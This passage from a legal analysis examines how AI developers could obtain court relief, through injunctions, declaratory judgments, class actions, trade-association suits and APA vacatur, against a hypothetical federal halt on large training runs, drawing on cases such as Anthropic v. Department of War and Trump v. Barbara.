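A subsidiary is legally a separate company, so a general ban binds it in its own right. If one of A's subsidiaries owns the data centers or employs the engineers, it is simplest to name that subsidiary as a plaintiff. Otherwise A has to show that its run depends on the subsidiary, just as it would for an outside supplier. If the injunction protects "A and its subsidiaries" without a cutoff date, A could free a small developer from the halt by acquiring it, so the government would have good reason to ask for a list of the subsidiaries covered.

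The sample halt stops training, so it does not restrict A's customers, but a halt on using certain models would. If a hospital faced a fine for using A's model, A could not sell to it, even with an injunction that protected only A. Complete relief for A would then have to cover the hospital's use of A's models, though the halt would still bar the hospital from using B's.

Whether an order protects A's future models depends on how the judge describes the forbidden conduct. An order against enforcing the permit rule "against A" covers every training run that A starts while the order lasts, but an order about one named run covers only that run. The government would argue for the narrower wording because standing requires an actual or imminent injury, and interference with a model that A may train in three years is neither. A's best answer is evidence that it trains models on a regular schedule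 and has already budgeted the next runs. It could add that the legal defect would be the same each time, so separate suits would only repeat the first.

Neither wording would necessarily protect A from a new measure. If the government replaced the permit rule with one based on a different statute, A would probably have to challenge the new rule too.

An injunction would protect A at data centers in every state, so where they are matters less than which officials A has sued. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction also binds the defendants' officers, employees and agents, and others who act in concert with them after receiving notice of it. If the Commerce Department issues permits and the Justice Department prosecutes violations, A should sue both to avoid a later dispute over whether prosecutors were acting in concert with Commerce.

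### The claim that A needs its rivals freed

A might also argue that its relief is incomplete while B, C, D and E are still under the halt. Chip makers might not expand production, and cloud companies might not build new data centers, for a single customer. A's researchers might also have less published work from other laboratories to learn from. Over several years, these effects could harm A substantially.

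But the government can easily free A and still stop B, because the sample halt works through permits, which officials grant or refuse to one developer at a time. B's freedom would therefore not be an incidental benefit of freeing A, as the other neighbors' quiet is in CASA's example of the noisy neighbor. It would take a second act, which A wants because of what chip makers, investors and researchers might then decide to do. A judge would probably find that reason too speculative, especially as B competes with A.

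A shared data center is closer to the noisy-neighbor example. Suppose officials enforce the halt by cutting power to a building where A and several small developers rent space. If the court cannot restore power to A's machines alone, it may order the whole building reconnected, which would incidentally benefit the other tenants. A's injunction would give them only electricity, and they would still need permits for any run above the threshold.

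### Injunctions cut down to named plaintiffs

Courts have already narrowed broad injunctions in this way. *Talbott v. United States* concerns the Trump administration's ban on transgender people serving in the military. In March 2025, the district judge blocked the ban generally, but the courts later limited that protection to the named plaintiffs, so service members with the same objection who had not sued needed another remedy.

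The government's request for Supreme Court review of the case was still pending in early November 2026. The Court's docket for *United States, et al., Petitioners v. Nicolas Talbott, et al* (2026) shows that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on June 1 and that on August 27 the government asked the justices to review the decision. The plaintiffs filed their opposition on November 2.

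The injunction in *National Job Corps Association v. Department of Labor*, a dispute over the closing of federal job-training centers, was also narrowed to cover only the plaintiffs.

The five large developers could get around this fairly easily by suing together. Plaintiffs may do so if their claims arise from the same events and share a common question, and a challenge to one permit rule would meet that condition. If all five joined the complaint, an injunction limited to named plaintiffs would cover them all. The main obstacle is that a company that sells to the federal government or needs its approval for a power plant may prefer to let somebody else sue. Naming each plaintiff is also impractical for the many small developers under the halt, some of which may not know they need protection until they plan a larger run.

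### Anthropic v. Department of War

The closest real case began as a contract dispute. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. These measures did not forbid Anthropic to train models, but they threatened its business partly by frightening the companies it dealt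 with. A halt would similarly threaten A through another company if it bound A's cloud provider.

Anthropic sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press. It had also given the company no notice or chance to respond, which probably violated the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee. The designation and Hegseth's announcement probably violated the APA as well. Insisting on contract terms did not make Anthropic a likely saboteur, and the department had skipped steps that the statute requires.

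At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all", but the government declined to accept an order against the ban. More than 100 business customers had already contacted Anthropic with concerns, and three deals that were close to signing, worth over $180 million in total, had collapsed. Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

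The remedy therefore had to affect companies that were not in the case. In the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Lin barred the department from enforcing Hegseth's ban in any manner and from instructing any contractor to carry it out. Anthropic was the only plaintiff, yet the order removed a threat to everyone who wanted to buy from the company. A developer could cite this to support an order that covers its cloud provider.

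The comparison is limited because Hegseth's ban concerned only dealings with Anthropic, so Lin could block all of it without helping any rival. She did not have to decide how CASA applies to a measure that binds a whole industry. A judge in A's case would have to separate the provider's work for A from its work for B.

Lin also required evidence about each defendant she enjoined. Anthropic asked her to enjoin 17 agencies and the Executive Office of the President. It produced evidence that each of the 17 used its technology, had said it would stop, or helped other agencies get access, and Lin enjoined them all. She left out the Executive Office because no evidence showed it had acted on the President's announcement, but she warned it not to work with the enjoined agencies to get around the order. A developer that wants its cloud provider, chip supplier and university partner covered will probably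 need evidence about each of them too.

The injunction did not require anyone to use Claude. The department could switch to another supplier, and every agency could still do anything it could lawfully do before February 27. An injunction for A would likewise let A train its model without requiring the government to buy it.

### The final judgment in California

The administration was appealing the March injunction by April 8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the administration still viewed the company as a supply chain risk pending appeal. But the injunction stayed in force, and the government had complied with it for more than five months when Lin decided the case on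 August 27.

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had abandoned much of its original explanation. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI models and relied mainly on a claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

Five agencies, including Commerce and NASA, had taken only interim steps, so Anthropic could not challenge them under the APA, which requires final agency action. They still lost on the constitutional claims, which have no such requirement. Three other agencies had taken no relevant action and won on every claim. Anthropic also lost its separate argument that the President had exceeded his powers. Lin applied *Dalton*, the shipyard case, and found that Anthropic had not developed its constitutional argument enough.

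The government then argued that Anthropic did not need an injunction if the court cancelled the designation. It relied on *Monsanto* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that an injunction is unwarranted if vacatur, the less drastic remedy, repairs the injury. Lin answered that vacatur would give Anthropic no relief on its constitutional claims about the President's announcement, and would not stop agencies from carrying out that announcement again or retaliating in new ways. A would have a similar reason to ask for both remedies if it feared that the government would replace a cancelled rule with an informal instruction.

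Lin also refused to suspend the permanent injunction for seven days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the California case as closed on the day of the judgment.

### The designation outside the injunction

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Lin's orders covered the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Anthropic had to challenge the other designation, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court exclusive review.

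A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the § 4713 designation is the broader of the two because it applies to the department's information technology purchases generally, while § 3252 concerns sensitive national security systems. Under a standard contract clause, contractors may not use a designated company's products "as part of the performance" of a covered contract, even if they never deliver them to the government. A contractor that discovers such use must report it within three business days. On an aggressive reading, the clause could cover a programmer who uses Claude to write software that ends up in a military system. The government had told Lin that the § 3252 designation did not prohibit such use.

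On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to Bloomberg Government, the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

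The court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the opinion in the Xinjiang textile case, concluded that Hegseth had stayed within both the statute and the Constitution. The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling expanded the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

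On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, with that request still pending, Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. Neither of Anthropic's two cases has settled.

Anthropic won a permanent injunction against one designation. The injunction protected its work for civilian agencies and its private business with military contractors. But a similar designation from the same dispute remained in effect because it was not before the California court.

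The government could do the same to A, for example by issuing the sample halt as a Commerce rule and sending A a separate order under a statute with its own review process. A would have to defeat both before it could train, so its first injunction might not be enough even if it were as broad as CASA allows.

### What a declaratory judgment adds

A declaratory judgment states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to do anything. Under the Declaratory Judgment Act of 1934, a federal court can issue one at the request of an interested party, whether or not that party also seeks an injunction. A developer subject to a permit rule could ask the court to declare that the rule is unlawful and that the developer may train models without a permit.

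In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), the Supreme Court treated a declaration as a milder remedy than an injunction. An official who violates an injunction can be held in contempt of court and fined or jailed, but ignoring a declaration is not contempt. The government normally respects a final judgment against it. If it ignored the declaration, A would have to ask the court for an injunction. If prosecutors charged A anyway, A could rely on the judgment in its defense.

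A declaration is most useful when the judge is reluctant to issue an injunction. A judge might find the halt unlawful but think that officials will obey without an order, or that A has not shown irreparable harm. A declaration would still give A a binding ruling that it could show to its cloud provider, lenders and insurers. The provider would want to check whether the declaration covers hosting A's runs, since one that covers only A's rights might leave the provider exposed to penalties.

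The remedy also helps against presidential orders. In the Anthropic case, the government argued that the court could not declare the President's announcement unlawful because courts cannot issue declaratory judgments against a President. Lin replied that the President was not a party and that the relief was aimed at the agencies carrying out his instruction. A could use the same approach against a halt that the President signed.

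A declaration usually comes at the end of a case, so it would not help A restart a run in the first weeks of a halt. It also would not give B any rights, and under *Mendoza* the government could argue the whole question again in B's case.

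## Class actions and suits by trade associations

Developer B can get the protection of an injunction without suing if it belongs to a class that another developer represents in court. The suitable class for a halt is a Rule 23(b)(2) class, in which one injunction protects all members against the same conduct. Class members count as parties for most purposes, so an injunction for a nationwide class is consistent with CASA. A class is especially useful against a presidential order or an act of Congress because a court cannot vacate either.

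Courts certified nationwide classes long before CASA. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the Supreme Court approved a nationwide class of Social Security recipients who objected to how the government recovered overpaid benefits, though with one change to the class definition. The justices found no geographical limit in Rule 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (2026). But they warned that a nationwide class can keep other courts from considering the same question. The trial judge had left out residents of Hawaii and eastern Pennsylvania, where similar suits were already under way. If a developer had already sued over the halt in Virginia, a judge in California could likewise leave that developer out of a class.

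Rule 23 applies in district courts. If Congress sent challenges to a halt straight to a court of appeals, as some statutes do, developers could not count on being able to sue as a class there, though that court might be able to set aside the entire agency rule imposing the halt.

### The number of developers

A class must have so many members that naming them all as plaintiffs would be impracticable. There is no fixed minimum, but courts generally accept a class of more than 40. The five large developers are too few to form a class, and they can sue together instead.

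Small developers could form a class if the halt stops enough of them. Thousands of start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train anything close to the threshold, so the halt does not injure them directly. The plaintiffs would need evidence, such as cloud bookings or investor documents, that well over 40 firms have planned training runs above the threshold. If they could find only 25, the government would argue that all 25 should join the complaint individually.

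A class of AI developers can include firms that do not exist yet. In *Barbara v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire certified a class of children denied citizenship under the birthright citizenship order. The government objected to including children not yet conceived. Judge Joseph Laplante replied that they would join the class at birth, when their claims would be ripe, and that a steady flow of new members makes it practically impossible to name everyone. A start-up that plans its first large training run next year could join the class of developers in the same way.

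### Common questions and typical claims

One question common to all class members is enough, but its answer has to settle a central issue for all of them at once. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of all the women who worked in the company's U.S. stores. They alleged discrimination in employment decisions, but local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, and the women could not identify one policy that explained all the decisions.

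A class should challenge the permit rule itself. The rule is a single policy, so the question of whether the Commerce Department had the power to impose the threshold has the same answer for every developer. A challenge to individual permit decisions would look more like *Wal-Mart*. If officials refused one permit because of weak security and another because of foreign investors, a judge would have to examine each refusal separately.

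The representative's claim must also be typical, meaning it arises from the same government conduct and rests on the same legal theory as the other members' claims. The facts can differ, so a start-up that rents its computing power can represent one that owns its chips. But a developer that had signed a pledge to pause would be a poor representative, because the government would spend much of the case arguing about the pledge.

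These two requirements probably keep customers out of a class of developers. The *Barbara* plaintiffs wanted to include the children's parents, but Laplante refused because the parents' injuries were too varied and the complaint was about the children's citizenship. Similarly, the halt would harm AI users in different ways, whether they are a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic model, a university laboratory that wanted to study it or a software company that planned to build on it. Users might need a separate class, and many would struggle to prove standing.

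An injunction can protect cloud companies that are not members of the class. If the developers in the class cannot train without cloud companies, the injunction can bar the government from penalizing anyone for hosting a member's training run, just as it could for a single plaintiff.

### Developers that gain from the halt

The fourth requirement, adequacy, is the hardest for AI developers to meet. The class needs competent lawyers, which should be easy to arrange, and a representative whose interests don't conflict with those of other members.

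Some other AI developers might prefer A to lose. Developer B might support a pause because it considers advanced AI dangerous but does not want to stop alone. Developer C might be a year behind A and welcome the time to catch up. A start-up that trains only small models could win customers while its larger rivals cannot release better ones.

Laplante found no such conflict in *Barbara*. One child's citizenship takes nothing from another child. AI developers compete, however, and a developer can lose its market because of a rival's training run. An antitrust case about drug wholesalers, *Valley Drug v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals* (2003), is closer to the developers' situation. Some of the largest wholesalers might have profited from the high prices that the others complained about. The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia sent the case back for more evidence on that point, because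 a class cannot include members who benefit from the conduct that harms the rest.

The plaintiffs in that case wanted money. Developers seeking an injunction could answer that it would not force anyone to train models. B could still pause, and would lose only the government's help in stopping its rivals, which B has no right to if the halt is unlawful. This is a good answer to a member that merely disapproves of the lawsuit, but a weaker one to C, whose business would suffer if the halt ended.

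A conflict can also arise among developers who all oppose the halt. Suppose a large developer represents the class and the government offers to settle by granting permits to firms that meet expensive security standards. The large developer could afford to meet the standards, but many small members of the class could not. The judge would have to approve a settlement, but might prefer to avoid the conflict by choosing a small developer as representative.

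Most of these difficulties depend on how the plaintiffs define the class. A class of all AI developers would include many firms that gain from the halt. A better definition would cover developers that have no permit and have planned a training run above the threshold. It could also exclude the five large companies, which can afford their own suits. A court would be much more likely to certify that class, though the government could still look for a member that hoped to benefit from the halt.

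### One injunction for every member

A (b)(2) class must also show that the government has acted on grounds that apply to the whole class, so that one injunction would help every member. In *Wal-Mart*, the Supreme Court described the remedy in such cases as "indivisible".

The government argued that the relief sought by the *Barbara* plaintiffs was divisible because a court could protect some children and not others. In CASA's example, by contrast, an order to stop loud music benefits all the neighbors. When relief can be divided, CASA limits a plaintiff to an injunction that protects only itself, and the government argued that divisibility also rules out a class. This argument would make it very difficult to protect a large group.

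Laplante rejected the argument because the Court in *Wal-Mart* itself called civil rights cases, including challenges to racial segregation, prime examples of (b)(2) classes. A court could have ordered a segregated school to admit a single Black child, yet judges ended segregation with orders for whole classes. The government could raise the same objection to a class of developers, since officials grant permits to one firm at a time. The answer would be the same, because a single order not to enforce the permit rule against any member would help them all.

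The class would fail if its members needed different orders. That could happen if the government had set different conditions for each developer in separate letters, or if some members wanted a higher threshold and others wanted only more time to comply.

### Members who cannot leave

In a class action for money, members usually receive notice and may opt out. Members of a (b)(2) class have no right to either, so B might learn from a news report that it belongs to one. The judge may still order notice, which would make sense if some developers were likely to object.

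B can rely on the injunction if the class wins, but generally can't bring the same claim again if the class loses at final judgment. Neither the denial of a preliminary injunction nor a loss in a suit where the judge never certified the class bars B's claim.

In CASA, the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that class actions have an advantage over universal injunctions because a class judgment binds every member, win or lose. This gives large developers a reason to stay out of a class, since five companies that sue separately have five chances to persuade a judge instead of one.

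A class certified in one court can also disrupt a member's case in another. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims of individual plaintiffs in the Washington birthright case because the New Hampshire class included their children. Just Security (2025) described the dismissal as a mistake. A developer that carefully chose its court could have its claims dismissed in the same way if another plaintiff won certification elsewhere of a class that included it.

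A class judgment binds absent members only if the representative adequately protected their interests, because the Constitution guarantees them due process. If an absent member later discovered that the representative had been working against it, it could argue that the judgment did not bind it. But it would have to make that argument in a new lawsuit, with the halt still in force.

### Barbara v. Trump

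Lawyers filed *Barbara* within hours of the CASA decision on June 27, 2025, and asked for a ruling within about a week. The class representatives were a pregnant asylum applicant from Honduras who lived in New Hampshire, two babies born in Utah and Florida, and a parent of each baby. On July 10 Laplante certified the class of children and barred the government from applying the citizenship order to them.

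He delayed the injunction for seven days to give the government time to appeal. The government did not appeal in that time, according to Just Security, and the injunction took effect on July 17, restoring nationwide coverage less than three weeks after CASA. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that the government itself had recommended a nationwide class as the proper route when it argued CASA (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2025).

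On September 26, the government asked the Supreme Court to take the case before the appeals court had ruled (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Trump v. Barbara*, 2025). The justices heard argument on April 1, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson joined (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Barbara*). The majority held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful but relied only on a federal statute, and Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissented (JURIST, *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling*, 2026).

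On June 30, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the New Hampshire ruling in *Trump v. Barbara*. The decision is encouraging for anyone planning a class action against a federal policy. But its holding concerns citizenship, and the case did not involve competing companies, so a judge would still have to decide whether one AI developer could adequately represent its competitors.

### The new class in CASA

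The CASA plaintiffs also turned their case into a class action on the day they lost, but they had to wait longer for a classwide injunction because their earlier injunction was still on appeal. Judge Deborah Boardman announced on July 16 that she would grant one if the appeals court returned the case to her, which it did later that month.

On August 7, 2025, she certified a class of children and issued the injunction. Like Laplante, she left out the parents, whose claims depended on circumstances such as which government benefits they wanted for their children. The government appealed the injunction but not the certification.

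The class helped the plaintiffs again a year later. About a month after the Supreme Court decided *Barbara*, President Trump issued a second order, which listed more categories of children who, in his view, were not citizens. The class was already certified, and on September 2, 2026, about three weeks after the order's official publication, Boardman barred the government from enforcing the order against class members. In *CASA, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland explained that the Supreme Court had already held that these children are citizens.

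A class of developers could get similarly fast relief if the government replaced one unlawful permit rule with another that had the same defect. But a new halt under a different statute would raise a new legal question, and the class would have to win again.

### Refugee and deportation classes

In *Pacito v. Trump*, a challenge to the suspension of refugee admissions, a federal court in Washington state issued a nationwide injunction before CASA was decided. The court certified a nationwide class in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like the CASA plaintiffs, the refugees used a class to seek broad protection they could no longer get from a universal injunction.

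Even if a court certifies a class, a higher court can suspend the injunction that protects it. In *D.V.D. v. Department of Homeland Security*, a judge in Massachusetts certified a nationwide class of immigrants whom the government might deport to countries other than their own. He ordered officials to give them notice and a chance to object. The Supreme Court suspended that injunction without explanation on June 23, 2025, four days before CASA.

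The justices have since let the administration resume third-country deportations for now and have agreed to review whether the practice is legal (Law360, *Justices Allow Third-Country Removals To Resume, For Now*). A judge in Washington, D.C., certified a class of asylum seekers challenging the international agreements behind some of these deportations (Law360, *Asylum-Seekers Win Class Cert. For Third-Country Challenge*). The government had argued that the class did not qualify.

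One immigration statute forbids courts to certify classes in certain challenges to fast-track deportation orders. Congress could put a similar provision in a law that halts AI development. Each small developer would then have to sue for itself or find another form of broad relief.

### Relief before final certification

Class certification can take many months because the judge must conduct what the Supreme Court calls a "rigorous analysis", often with evidence and a hearing. A halted developer may not be able to wait that long, but judges sometimes certify a class provisionally so that they can issue a preliminary injunction for its members. In the deportation case *J.G.G. v. Trump*, a judge provisionally certified a class on the day the plaintiffs filed suit. The Supreme Court later overturned his order because the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong district.

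Courts can certify a class provisionally without lowering the standard of proof. In *Barbara*, Laplante required the plaintiffs to prove each Rule 23 requirement by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), though he could still change the class later. But legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick has called provisional certification a "quick-and-dirty assessment". In a dispute over AI, the evidence about who competes with whom would take longer to examine than the facts in *Barbara*, which were largely the same for every child.

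Some courts have protected a class before certifying it. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court temporarily stopped the government from deporting a group of Venezuelans it accused of belonging to a gang. The justices said that courts may give a proposed class temporary relief to preserve the courts' jurisdiction. Courts might not have been able to help the men once the government had deported them. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that a court was likely to certify the class.

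William Rubenstein, a Harvard law professor, called *A.A.R.P.* a fairly strong precedent because the vote was 7–2 on this point (Harvard Law School, *Supreme Court decision an enormous assistance to plaintiffs seeking relief*). Other scholars think it is hard to reconcile with CASA, which came a month later. Lower courts have been cautious. In *Tincher v. Noem* (2026), the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for several Midwestern states, suspended an injunction that protected a broad uncertified class. It called this relief "just a universal injunction by another name" and thought the class had no chance of certification. A judge in Washington, D.C., considered the law unclear and quickly certified a class of Guatemalan children instead.

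Developers would have a weaker argument for relief before certification than the Venezuelans had. Delaying a training run can be very expensive, but the court can still lift the halt six months later. A start-up about to run out of funds would have a stronger case. Asking for provisional certification from the start, with evidence on every requirement, would still be safer. The complaint must also ask for a permanent injunction, because Rule 23(b)(2) does not allow a class that seeks only preliminary relief.

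### The dispute over easy certification

Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, warned in his CASA concurrence that the universal injunction would "return from the grave" if judges certified nationwide classes without following Rule 23 strictly. He accepted that such classes may be proper in some cases, but wrote that hasty certification can be unfair to absent class members and put pressure on defendants to settle. He also noted that the losing side can ask an appeals court to review a certification decision immediately.

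The majority did not respond to these warnings. But it treated the class action as the modern form of the bill of peace, so a properly certified class is much easier to defend under CASA's historical test than a universal injunction. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that plaintiffs may sometimes seek preliminary relief for a statewide, regional or nationwide class, as long as judges follow the proper procedures.

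Legal scholars disagree about how difficult those procedures are. Vladeck argued in *What Does the Birthright Citizenship Ruling Portend?* that Supreme Court decisions from the early 2010s made nationwide classes harder to certify. David Marcus replied that those decisions almost all concerned claims for money, and that courts have overwhelmingly certified classes against uniform government policies whose legality a judge can decide for everyone at once. Justice Sotomayor took a middle view, calling the (b)(2) class an important tool but an imperfect substitute because of its cost, delay and demands for evidence.

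The cases since CASA mostly support Marcus, because judges certified nationwide classes within weeks when one policy harmed every member in the same way. A uniform permit rule resembles those policies. But AI developers compete with each other, while immigrants facing the same order rarely do, so Alito's demand for a careful analysis would matter more for a class of developers.

Another scholar, Michael Morley, objects to nationwide classes even when judges apply Rule 23 carefully. He argues that such classes let one trial court decide the law for the whole country, which was also a common complaint about universal injunctions. He has proposed geographical limits on classes, but Congress has not adopted that approach. The No Rogue Rulings Act, which the House passed in April 2025, would restrict injunctions to the parties but still let plaintiffs obtain relief for people they represent under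 the federal rules.

### Suits by trade associations

A trade association can ask for an injunction that protects its members, without certifying a class. A group of AI companies could sue over the halt even if the halt did not bind the group itself. This is called associational standing. The test comes from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), in which a body representing Washington's apple industry challenged a North Carolina labeling law. An association may sue if:

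- at least one of its members could sue in its own right;
- the interests at stake are relevant to the association's purpose;
- neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part in the case.

A trade association does not need 40 members or a representative whose claim is typical. But the injunction would protect only its members, so other developers would remain under the halt.

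In Trump v. CASA, two of the plaintiffs, CASA and the Asylum Seeker Advocacy Project, are membership organizations. The government asked to limit the injunction to the five individual plaintiffs and the eleven members identified in the complaint. The justices left the question to the lower courts. According to the Just Security analysis, this effectively refused the government's request, since the justices did not narrow the injunctions on that ground.

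Justice Thomas has doubts about the doctrine of associational standing as a whole. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), he objected that an association can win relief for all its members after showing that only one of them has an injury, even if millions of others have none. No other justice joined his opinion, and he acknowledged that the Court consistently applies the doctrine.

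According to Just Security, the Court is unlikely to abandon the rule that an association can sue if one of its members is injured, partly because so many precedents support it and partly because relief for uninjured members changes nothing in practice. If a trade group won an injunction against the sample halt, a member that trained only small models would gain nothing, because the halt never restricted it. The stronger reason for caution about the rule is that a large association could protect a whole industry through one injured member. But those members chose to join the association, unlike the strangers whom a universal injunction protects.

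The Supreme Court has already refused to make associations use class actions instead of suing on their members' behalf. In *International Union, UAW v. Brock* (1986), the labor secretary argued that a union should have to meet Rule 23's requirements. The Court rejected this argument because people often join an organization so that it can defend their interests, and because the organization may have expertise and money that individual plaintiffs lack.

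### What a technology trade group would have to show

A trade association should name at least one member whose work the halt has stopped. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that an environmental organization with so many members must have some who were injured. A technology group would need a declaration from a member that had planned a training run above the threshold and could not get a permit. Naming several such members would be safer, in case one received a permit, went bankrupt or left the group.

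The association's purpose should be easy to prove if its charter mentions technology policy or the interests of AI companies. The third condition depends on what the group asks for. A challenge to Commerce's power to issue the permit rule needs little evidence from individual members, and so does a request for an order not to enforce the rule against them. If the group also wanted protection for each member's chip supplier and university partners, a judge might need to examine every member's contracts. Claims for lost profits would almost certainly require the members themselves to take part.

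Conflicts among members could be a problem here too. A large technology association might include a developer that wants to train, a rival that benefits from the halt and a cloud company that mainly wants to sell computing. *Hunt* does not expressly require members to agree, but appeals courts have disagreed about whether an association may bring a suit that would harm some of its members. A group of only small developers that oppose the halt would avoid most of this risk. A broader association should at least follow its own rules for approving lawsuits.

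Members may also have to identify themselves after a win. In his CASA concurrence, Thomas rejected the idea that the burden of disclosing membership to the government could justify a universal injunction. A developer that had stayed out of the case to protect its federal contracts might have to tell officials that it belonged to the association. The association could ask the judge to keep the membership list confidential, but prosecutors would need some way to check whom they may not charge.

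The court should also specify whether its order covers firms that join the association later. If it does, a firm could pay a membership fee after the trial and gain the same protection as the companies that took the risk of suing. The government would probably ask for a cutoff date, which would let it enforce the halt against newer members but not older ones.

A trade group probably cannot represent a class of developers. Vladeck says organizations like CASA cannot be class plaintiffs because Rule 23 requires "persons". The rule's wording suggests a simpler reason, which is that a representative must be a member of the class. An association that speaks for start-ups stopped by the halt is not itself a member, although the start-ups are.

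A trade association and a class representative can still sue together. In CASA, the nonprofits remained plaintiffs alongside individual members, who represented the class. A trade association could similarly sue alongside a small developer representing the class, so that the association's members would have a separate claim to protection if the judge refused to certify the class.

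## Vacatur and stays under the APA

If the sample halt were a Commerce Department rule and developer A persuaded a court to vacate it under the APA, the rule would no longer bind anyone. Developer B could then train as soon as A won, without needing a class or a trade association. The government denies that the APA lets courts vacate a rule for everyone, and in October 2026 it asked the Supreme Court to decide the question, according to Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). Lower courts continue to vacate rules in the meantime.

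### Sections 706(2) and 705

Section 706(2) of title 5 directs a court to "hold unlawful and set aside agency action" that breaks the law. Courts have traditionally treated this as a power to vacate and have probably cancelled tens of thousands of agency decisions since 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025).

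Until that ruling, Section 705 lets a court "postpone the effective date of an agency action" or "preserve status or rights" to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. A stay pending appeal, by contrast, suspends a lower court's ruling and can put the agency's rule back into effect.

The two remedies require different proof. For vacatur, A has to show only that the rule is final agency action and is unlawful. For a section 705 stay, A has to pass the same four-part test as for a preliminary injunction. A must show that it will probably win the case and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the stay, and the judge must also weigh the public interest and the harm to the government. If the district judge refuses, A can ask the appeals court for a section 705 stay.

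A should sue before the halt takes effect. Otherwise, the government could argue that no court can postpone a date that has already passed. A would answer that the court can still preserve A's rights, but suing early avoids the dispute.

### A stay that ended the case

Hospitals used section 705 successfully in *American Hospital Association v. Kennedy*. Under the federal 340B program, drug makers sell medicines at a discount to certain hospitals and clinics. The health department planned a pilot in which participating manufacturers would charge the wholesale price first and rebate the discount later (Krieg DeVault, *First Circuit Blocks 340B Rebate Pilot Program; Upfront Discounts Remain in Effect*, 2026).

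The hospitals sued on December 1, 2025, a month before the pilot was due to start, arguing that the pilot was arbitrary and capricious. On December 29, Chief Judge Walker of the federal court in Maine blocked it for everyone. The department had argued that CASA limited him to protecting the plaintiffs. Walker replied that CASA had not changed the APA's remedies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026).

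The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, unanimously refused to suspend Walker's order on January 7. The department then reviewed its full record and concluded that the record would probably not change the outcome. Both sides asked Walker to cancel the pilot, and he did on February 10, ten weeks after the hospitals sued.

An AI developer would want to copy the timing but name the relief more carefully. Lawyers and judges described Walker's order as a preliminary injunction, although its breadth came from the APA. Because CASA limits injunctions, the developer should explicitly request a section 705 stay and seek an injunction only as an alternative.

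### Cancelling the rule and commanding officials

Vacatur removes the rule without ordering anyone to do anything, whereas an injunction leaves the rule in place but forbids officials to enforce it against certain people.

The difference mattered in *Dorcas International Institute v. USCIS*, which is probably the recent case most like an AI halt. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for green cards, work permits, asylum and citizenship. In late 2025 it indefinitely paused decisions for people from certain countries, eventually 39, and separately paused all asylum applications. It also told staff to re-examine benefits already granted to people from those countries and to count an applicant's country as a negative factor. Nonprofits and unions sued.

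On June 5, 2026, McConnell (2026) vacated all four policies in *Dorcas International Institute of Rhode Island v. USCIS*. He held that USCIS had a duty to decide applications and had stopped doing so. He also found that the agency had failed to explain itself properly or to consider people who had relied on the normal process. He refused to add an injunction because vacatur and a declaratory judgment already remedied the plaintiffs' injury.

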